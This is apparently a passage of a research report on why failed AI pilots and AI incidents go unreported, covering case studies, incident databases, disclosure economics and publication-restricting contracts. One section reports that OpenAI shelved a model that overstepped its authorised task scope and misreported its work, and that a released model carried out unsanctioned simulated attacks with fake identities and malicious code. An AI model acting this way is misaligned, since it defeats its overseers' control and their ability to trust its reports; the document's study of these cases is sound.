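Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course faster because the people affected could challenge its figures. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, withdrew the cuts and admitted its assessment had been wrong.

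The reversal settled what would happen to the jobs, but it remained unclear whether the bot reduced calls. If the bank had used the bot to avoid hiring instead of to cut jobs, staff would have had less reason to dispute the 2,000 figure, and people might still cite it as a success.

### The audit of Watson at MD Anderson

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with IBM on a system that used the company's Watson software to recommend cancer treatments. By the time the project stalled, MD Anderson had paid outside firms $62 million, including $39 million to IBM, and doctors had never used the system to treat patients.

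The public knows these sums because MD Anderson belongs to a state university, whose auditors reviewed the project in November 2016. The review attracted wide attention in February 2017, about five months after IBM stopped supporting the system. The auditors found that the hospital had bypassed its normal purchasing procedures and repeatedly extended a six-month contract. They also found that the system did not work with the hospital's new electronic patient records.

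The auditors were examining purchasing, and they expressly gave no opinion on the science or on how well the system worked. IBM maintained that the project had succeeded and that the hospital could have put the system into use. Nothing in the audit refutes that, although a system that can't read a hospital's current records isn't ready for its patients. The auditors documented a badly managed project. Their findings don't show whether Watson gave bad advice about cancer, although people often cite the case as proof that it did.

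### The Epic sepsis model

Outside researchers can measure performance directly if they have the right data. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

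Wong and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well Epic's model separated patients with and without sepsis. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's documentation listed values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

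At the alert level examined, the model would have flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold doesn't affect the AUC, because it only trades missed cases for false alarms. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients can raise the AUC, and Epic recommended this when it overhauled the model in 2022. The AUC of 0.63 therefore applies only to the original version.

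In 2024 another Michigan team found a likely reason for the weak result. The original model did little better than chance when the team counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Its inputs included signs that treatment was under way, such as orders for medicines, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors' existing suspicions. A hospital testing any warning system could check how much warning it gives staff before they suspect the problem themselves.

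Hospitals had long used the Epic model routinely, so it was not a failed pilot, but it shows how long a weakness can go unpublished even after a model is in routine use. Wong and colleagues used patient records that ended in October 2019 and published their paper 20 months later. They could do the study because their hospital ran the model and had records of which patients had developed sepsis. Any of the other hospitals using the model could in principle have done the same.

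### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 that produced one of the best-known negative results about AI at work. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, and had them list 246 tasks they needed to do. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. It published the results in July, soon after the trial ended.

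In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. If METR had only asked them, it would have recorded a clear success. This is a serious problem for pilots that rely on users' own estimates, as the British government's Copilot trial did.

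The slowdown in METR's first trial is out of date, because it concerned early-2025 tools and programmers who knew their own code extremely well. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considered even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so in this case the missing results were mostly successes. METR learned about the missing tasks only because it asked, and it then decided to redesign the experiment.

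### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The most prominent recent case became public on 28 September 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The model had not reached customers, so it counts as a failed pilot only in the loose sense that OpenAI tested it and then dropped it.

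The public learned roughly what had gone wrong. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within the task it had permission to do and did not accurately report what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). It performed worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

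The two weaknesses are worse together, because a user who can't trust the model's account of its work may not notice that it went too far. Jain also hinted that the cause was the model's increased persistence in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Jain's quoted remarks contain no scores, no examples of what the model did and no definition of the "bar" it had missed. OpenAI had just published a score for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on a test it built to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% without its usual safeguards. If GPT-6.1 Astra took the same test, a score of either 1% or 40% would be "worse than its predecessor".

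OpenAI normally publishes such results when it releases a model. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long technical report dated 3 September, has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users about code, coping with a broken search tool, and tests by outside evaluators. The company's website for these reports covers systems it has deployed. This creates a file drawer, even if nobody intended one, because a model with mediocre results gets a detailed public report, while a model with results bad enough to stop its release can end up with a few quotations in the news.

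A published score also isn't enough on its own. On the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes fake identities and malicious code among its methods. Readers who had seen only the published score of 0% would have judged the model far too favourably.

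It was unclear whether OpenAI had dropped the model or postponed it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a decision not to release it, but Beaumont calls it a delay. Jackson says OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The unpublished test results could therefore help users judge products that OpenAI did release.

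OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, in the card's opening highlights, the new models were about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the two weaknesses of GPT-6.1. Because the highlights compare the new models only with GPT-6 Astra, readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI had mostly fixed the problem or had released models that have it nearly as badly as GPT-6.1.

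The public also doesn't know how long OpenAI had the results before the *Journal*'s report, or whether it would have announced them otherwise. The company does volunteer some bad news. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI told a reporter it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the coming Astra model and would expand its testing. But warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises its power, an advantage the company doesn't get from admitting that a model misleads its users.

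Jackson expected some people to dismiss OpenAI's decision to shelve the model as publicity too. Jackson's answer was that investors had been reacting badly to safety news and that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. The timing is fairly good evidence that the concerns were real. Jackson objected mainly to a private company making such a decision alone when it had strong financial reasons to release. Without the test results, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the models it did release.

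### Why cases don't give a failure rate

A single well-documented case can prove that a problem is possible, which is useful to know however common the problem is. METR's first trial proved that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up, and a buyer who knows this can time the work instead of asking users whether it went faster. The cases also show who was able to reveal a failure, such as state auditors at MD Anderson and a union at Commonwealth Bank.

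Known cases can't show how often AI projects fail, because they leave out the failures that never became public. They may also differ from those unknown failures. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten projects fail at famous AI developers and 1,000 fail at ordinary companies. If half of the first group and 1% of the second become public, people will hear of five failures at developers and ten at companies. Developers will then account for a third of the known failures but only about 1% of all failures. In practice, reporters do watch OpenAI more closely than they watch a regional insurer.

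Research reviews can make famous cases look more typical than they are, because reviewers tend to choose examples that readers know. For *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, Tsitiridis, Perakis and colleagues (2026) screened more than 11,000 records on health care and AI. Their summary uses "high-profile clinical-AI failures" to illustrate the consequences of running advanced analytics on inadequate infrastructure. Inadequate infrastructure may explain the famous failures, but the obscure ones could have had different causes, such as staff who found a tool slow and stopped using it.

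Interviews can uncover some of those less famous failures. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 19 people, nearly all of them health professionals in cancer care, and identified them only by number. Most were using, introducing or evaluating AI tools. On the whole they thought the tools helped, but unsuccessful attempts to adopt AI came up often enough to form one of the study's 28 subthemes. Like RAND's interviews, these can't give a failure rate, but they let the researchers hear about failed attempts without waiting for an audit, a lawsuit or a leak.

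## What AI incident databases capture and miss

Audits, lawsuits and leaks have made enough AI failures public to fill several incident databases. These databases have thousands of entries, so they depend less on a few famous cases than most accounts of AI failure do. But nearly all the entries come from news reports, so the databases mainly record failures that reporters hear about.

### The three main databases

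The computer scientist Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is modeled on aviation accident records. It opened to the public in 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't investigate whether the allegations are true. The newest entry at the end of July 2026 was number 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

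The second database is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which describes itself as an independent public interest initiative. It also reviews submissions from anyone. On its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks especially for cases in which someone suffered demonstrable harm or secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public". That definition excludes failures that nobody outside hears about.

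In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AIID had 657. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,872 separate incidents since 2016 across the two databases as of September 2026.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the third and largest database, the mostly automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out AI incidents and "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

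On 5 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Some of the latest hazards were only warnings or plans, such as a speech by the head of MI6, the British intelligence service, and Tesla's goal of worldwide autonomous driving by 2027. Two entries dated 4 December described the same fall in Bitcoin's price. After Allmendinger and colleagues removed hazards and duplicates from the September 2026 list, the monitor added 6,129 incidents to those in the other two databases, for a total of 9,001.

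### Six filters between a harm and a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise that AI contributed to it. Someone must also make a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident.

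Nobody has measured how many events pass each filter, so the table uses invented rates for 1,000 robotaxi collisions and 1,000 harmful mistakes in AI-drafted hospital discharge letters. Multiplying the rates gives the share of events that reaches the database, because each rate applies only to events that passed the filters above it.

| Filter | Collisions that pass | Collisions left | Letter mistakes that pass | Letter mistakes left |
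|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution to AI | 90% | 900 | 50% | 250 |
| Recording | 100% | 900 | 60% | 150 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 810 | 10% | 15 |
| Capture by the database | 80% | 648 | 40% | 6 |
| Scope | 100% | 648 | 50% | 3 |

The two kinds of harm are equally common in this example, but the database would contain 216 collisions for every mistake in a letter. A collision happens in the street, where bystanders can see that the car has no driver. A patient whose letter omits a medicine may never connect a later illness with the letter, and the hospital may blame the doctor who signed it.

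Disclosure filters out a larger share of the letters that reach it than any other step does, but even if hospitals disclosed every mistake they had recorded, only 30 of the 1,000 would reach the database, instead of three. The other 970 would be missing because nobody noticed them, connected them with AI, wrote them down or passed them on to the database, or because they fell outside its definition.

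Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to best capture sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and have the means to complain. As a contrasting example, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

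### Why failed pilots and near misses rarely qualify

A pilot that showed no benefit would be left out of the AIID even if its results were public, because it harmed nobody. Atherton and McGregor's rules normally exclude ordinary inconvenience and errors that stay within testing. The OECD's definitions require actual or plausible harm. The suicide-risk software that the US Department of Veterans Affairs dropped was therefore not an incident, although other hospitals could have learned from the result. AIAAIC might accept a useless tool that caused public controversy, but most useless tools cause none. Incident databases therefore couldn't provide a failure rate for pilots even if every organisation reported everything.

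The requirement for an actual event excludes other useful material too. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the AIID's launch, its editors had a backlog of submissions about risks that did not meet the definition of an incident. The editors call these "issues". A model weakness found in a laboratory study is an issue until it causes harm or nearly does.

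The AIID accepts near misses, but only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

This distinction could exclude many of the near misses that pilots produce, because the AIID's definition of an AI system can include its human operators and the procedures around it. A nurse whose job is to check every dose the software suggests could count as one of the system's own safeguards, in which case a wrong dose that the nurse caught would not qualify as a near miss. Organisations often have staff check an AI system's work during a pilot.

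A near miss also needs a public source to enter a database. One OECD entry for 5 December 2026 describes a scammer who used AI-generated pictures to ask an 81-year-old man in Taiwan for money. Bank staff and police recognised the pictures as fakes and stopped the payment, so people outside the man's household knew about it. Near misses inside a company, such as the illegal onion contract that Anthropic's AI agents nearly signed, usually have no outside witnesses.

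### What developers add after an incident

Even when a failure enters a database, the entry may not explain what caused the failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators may need an AI agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of the tools it used. News reports seldom contain these, and companies may consider them too sensitive to publish.

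The AIID's editors tried to fill this gap by collecting official responses from the organisations that built or used the systems. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses, but the paper found that 97% of these did not meet the database's own definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers, and others quoted a company's reply to a journalist.

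Only five were official statements that organisations volunteered. They included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a Google statement about inaccurate historical pictures from its Gemini chatbot. The organisations promised to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently.

The database also includes the Epic sepsis model. One response quotes a company spokesperson saying that customers could adapt the model to their own practice, but this doesn't explain why the model missed so many cases.

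### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, must publish their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Under this standard, called financial materiality, harm to other people counts only if it could also cost the company money, for example through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. The alternative, impact materiality, would cover harm to people even if it cost the company nothing.

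Allmendinger and colleagues compared the 9,001 incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. They then checked whether the company involved had warned of the same type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next regular filing. They could make both comparisons for 1,901 incidents. The few incidents that a company reported directly also count as disclosed afterwards.

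| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Coverage depended heavily on the kind of harm. In their filings, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, Google's owner, Alphabet, included a warning that matched a November 2024 incident in which Gemini told a student to die, but none that matched another incident that month, in which changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

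The difference could arise by chance, because some companies warn of many more risks than others. To check this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly reassigned the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. On average, 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms had earlier warnings in the shuffled data, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Chance therefore can't explain why earlier warnings of social harms were so rare.

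A warning about a type of risk is much less informative than a report of a failure. Company filings reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). When a company had already warned of the risk, it left the warning unchanged after 45% of incidents and made only uninformative changes after another 44%. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to a warning without acknowledging that the risk had already led to an incident.

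The 50% coverage rate is probably too high, because a general warning about inaccurate AI output counts as disclosure for any incident of that type. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues accepted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of incidents had no match. Warnings have become more common, though. The share of incidents with no matching warning before or after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

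The study covers only a small part of the world's AI use. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company, and five large companies account for 76% of the matched ones. All the incidents had become public, so the results can't show what companies do about failures that outsiders don't discover.

A missing warning also doesn't prove that a company broke the law. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company. By the same reasoning, almost no large company would have to tell investors about a failed pilot.

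### Why rising counts do not show rising danger

The AIID's editors added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. Atherton warns against using such figures to measure how often harm occurs, because many entries concern older events and the mix depends on what editors choose to research. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around an election and then searched back through the local press. The previous roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) also included results from concentrated searches of Balkan news sources.

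A few people's choices can greatly affect these numbers. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AIID.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which multiply together:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a system a million times in one year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and 10% of the harms reach a database, which therefore gains 100 incidents. The next year people use the system four million times, one use in 2,000 causes harm, and 15% of the harms reach the database, which gains 300 incidents. The yearly count has tripled, although each use is half as likely to cause harm.

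Mengesha and colleagues separate these quantities by first defining a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then use the best available data to estimate the number of exposures and harms in two periods. If harm grows more slowly than exposure, harm per exposure has fallen.

They tried this on conversations in which American users told chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No one publishes the totals, so they combined estimates of weekly users with OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They roughly estimated the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's tests of its models' replies.

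| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The AIID alone shows a sixfold increase. The estimates suggest that total harm rose much less and that the risk per conversation fell, while the number of people harmed still grew. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two, they gave it a probability of only 59%. They gave a 10% probability to the risk per conversation rising along with use, and assigned 32% to trends too unclear to classify.

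The 60% figure is probably too high, because OpenAI's tests used especially difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's rates to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may respond quite differently. The trend is more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates both years equally cancels out. An incident database's trend is likewise more reliable than its totals if the database misses the same share of incidents every year, but not if its editors have just begun searching another country's newspapers.

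Applying this method to failed pilots would require the number of pilots in each period, which nobody counts. The OECD instead compares incidents with all AI news and finds that their share has fallen. That could mean AI has become safer, or that newspapers are publishing more articles about AI companies' profits.

### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both have missed. Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

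Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 200 incidents, or 30%. If the second is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should contain about 30% of those too, so the total is 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. The general formula is:

estimated total = (incidents in first list × incidents in second list) ÷ incidents in both

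The two databases together contain 440 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both have missed another 560.

The calculation assumes that an incident's presence in one list doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. This assumption doesn't hold for AI incident databases because they rely on the news. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably use many of the same sources.

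Suppose 10,000 incidents happen, newspapers report 1,000 of them, and each database includes a random selection of those 1,000. The expected overlap is still 60 and the estimate is still 1,000. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but the other 9,000 could not enter either database and so had no effect on the estimate.

The estimate could fall below the number of incidents in the news, because both databases are more likely to include heavily reported incidents. If that raised the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate would drop to 500. Poor matching raises the estimate. The OECD's system tends to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, which makes it harder to match the two lists. A researcher who recognised only 30 of the 60 shared incidents would estimate a total of 2,000.

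A more useful second list would come from outside the news, such as hospitals' internal error reports or insurers' claims records. Researchers could check how many of those incidents also appeared in a public database to estimate directly the share that becomes public. They would first have to persuade the hospitals or insurers to open their records.

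## Why organisations disclose failures or stay silent

Organisations volunteer few of their failures. Companies themselves reported under 2% of the AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings. A well-known argument in economics predicts the opposite, that nearly everyone will disclose if people assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

### Why silence should not last

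Sanford Grossman published the argument in 1981 in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom published it the same year in *Good News and Bad News*. Economists call the process unravelling.

Suppose ten vendors have each piloted an AI product, and the pilots scored 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Buyers know that every vendor has a score, and they pay more for a product they expect to be better. If all ten vendors stay silent, buyers expect the average, 5.5. The vendors with scores of 6 to 10 would earn more by publishing, so they publish. The silent vendors now have scores of 1 to 5, and buyers expect 3 from them, so the vendors with 4 and 5 publish too. That lowers the average of the rest to 2, and the vendor with 3 publishes. The vendor with 2 then publishes so that buyers don't confuse it with the vendor with 1. Only the vendor with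 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Buyers know that the vendor has a result.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Vendors can stay silent but can't lie.
- Everyone agrees on which results are bad.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

AI pilots violate all five to some degree. Most pilots appear on no public list, so a buyer usually can't tell whether a vendor or another customer has a result to hide. A vendor can also mislead without lying by publishing only the measures that improved.

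### How silence hides among organisations that never measured

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that every organisation has a result to disclose. In his model, some have none and can't prove it, so an organisation with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one of them.

A simple version shows how much this protects. Suppose that every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that a share p of organisations have measured one. Those with a result above some cut-off c publish it, and the rest stay silent. An organisation exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so c must equal the average that outsiders expect from a silent organisation. The silent group contains the 1 − p organisations that never measured, whose average would be 0.5, and the p × c that measured a result below the cut-off, whose average is c/2. This gives:

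c = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × c × c/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × c]

The solution is c = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)). If half of the organisations have measured a result, those with results below about 0.41 stay silent. If 90% have, the cut-off falls to about 0.24. The table applies the formula to 100 organisations.

| Organisations that measured | Cut-off | Publish | Measured but silent | Never measured | Average published result (true average 0.50) |
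|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 0.24 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 99 | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.55 |

When 50 organisations have measured their results, only 21 of the 71 silent ones are hiding a poor result. Outsiders who assumed the worst about all 71 would be wrong about most of them, so an organisation loses little by staying silent. When 90 have measured, 22 of the 32 silent ones are hiding a poor result, and outsiders have good reason to be suspicious.

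More measurement therefore leads to more disclosure, even when publication is voluntary. Raising the number of organisations that measure from 50 to 90 barely changes how many results stay hidden, but it more than doubles how many are disclosed. A trial registry would increase disclosure further if it showed which organisations had finished a trial, because they could no longer pretend to have no result.

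Dye's model probably understates the problem. It assumes that chance determines whether a manager has measured a result, but a manager who expects bad news can choose not to collect the figures. It also assumes that outsiders know how many organisations have measured a result, which they don't for AI pilots. Without that number, they can't work out how likely it is that a silent organisation is hiding a bad result.

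### The cost of publishing

Robert Verrecchia, another accounting researcher, changed a different assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). In his model, everyone has a result, but publishing it costs something, for instance because competitors can use the information.

Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An organisation with a result at the cut-off, c, gets c minus the cost of publishing if it publishes and c/2 if it stays silent. These are equal when c is twice the cost. Organisations therefore withhold the lowest fifth of results when the cost is 0.1, the lower half when it is 0.25, and all results when it is 0.5 or more. Costs also add to the effect that Dye described. If only half of the organisations have measured a result, a cost of 0.1 raises the cut-off from 0.41 to 0.52.

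Many of the results that organisations don't publish because of the cost are mediocre. A hospital whose pilot went slightly worse than average may not be ashamed of the result, but may still decide that publishing it isn't worth a month of a statistician's time and a review by lawyers.

In Verrecchia's model, companies still publish their best results first, which may not hold for AI. In the model, the cost of publishing is the same for every result, but a company that finds a very profitable use for an AI system helps competitors more by publishing than a company whose pilot failed.

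### An experiment on how people interpret silence

Even when disclosure is free and everyone knows a result exists, unravelling requires an audience that is suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

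In theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent, and receivers should guess 1 when they do. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would guess, and those who expected high guesses withheld more.

A small example shows why this stops the unravelling. If senders withhold every 1 and 2, the average hidden number is 1.5. If receivers guessed 1.5, a sender with a 2 would do better to reveal it. But if receivers guess 2.5, that sender does better by staying silent.

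The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Buyers of AI systems are in a similar position, since a hospital seldom learns what a silent vendor's other pilots found. Buyers also have a harder task than the players, who knew that the sender had a number. But a purchasing department can ask a vendor for the results of every earlier pilot and treat a refusal as a warning. A VoxEU column on disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

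### Reputation, share prices and lawsuits

A visible AI mistake can be expensive for a listed company. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which its chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the error, and Google's owner, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Investors were also worried about competition from Microsoft, so the error can't explain the whole fall. But a manager deciding whether to publish the results of a failed pilot may remember the headline better than the other causes.

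Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Companies that warn investors may also be better run, which could explain part of the difference. If the warning itself has an effect, companies have a reason to say broadly that their AI may make mistakes, but this gives them no reason to describe mistakes it has already made.

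Liability discourages detailed reports because a document describing a fault also proves that managers knew about it. American evidence law recognises a similar problem with repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally can't use a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent, since that would discourage companies from making them. But many courts do not extend this protection to the company's own investigation of what went wrong. A hospital could therefore face less legal risk from replacing a faulty AI tool than from writing an honest account of the fault.

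Securities law gives companies a reason to disclose failures, because they can be liable for misleading investors. A company may mislead investors if it presents a risk as hypothetical after the harm has happened. Even so, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had warned in advance of the relevant type of risk for 58% of incidents involving AI systems they only supplied, compared with 24% for systems they only used. Most organisations that run pilots are users. They may rely on general warnings about defective products, or know too little about a supplier's system to describe what could go wrong.

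### Contracts that restrict publishing test results

A software licence may prevent a customer from publishing a failed test, even if the customer wants to. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests of database software in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that prohibited customers from publishing such tests without its consent. Other software companies copied it, and programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses.

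Restrictions on discussing faults were also a problem in health care. In 2015 *Politico* used public records requests to obtain 11 hospital contracts with six large suppliers of electronic record systems. All but one had a clause that could keep a large amount of information about the product confidential. Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which stops suppliers of federally certified record software from restricting what customers say about its safety, security and usability, with some exceptions. This protection does not extend to banks or to hospitals that test AI software from uncertified suppliers.

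Courts can also reject such clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from telling customers that they could not publish reviews without its permission. But few customers would go to court over a three-month pilot that they have already ended.

Some suppliers now allow publication with conditions. Amazon's cloud computing terms let customers publish performance tests if they give enough detail for others to repeat the tests and allow Amazon to test their own products and publish the results. Requiring that detail is good scientific practice. The second condition could discourage a customer that sells competing software, but it would hardly matter to a town council.

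AI developers have imposed similar terms on the people who review their safety work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR, which published the review, changed none of its conclusions. If a developer vetoed a review, outsiders might never learn that it existed, so they could not count how many reviews had been vetoed.

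### Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment

The strongest recent example of withholding evidence to avoid helping competitors comes from METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, rather than from a failed pilot. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to three times.

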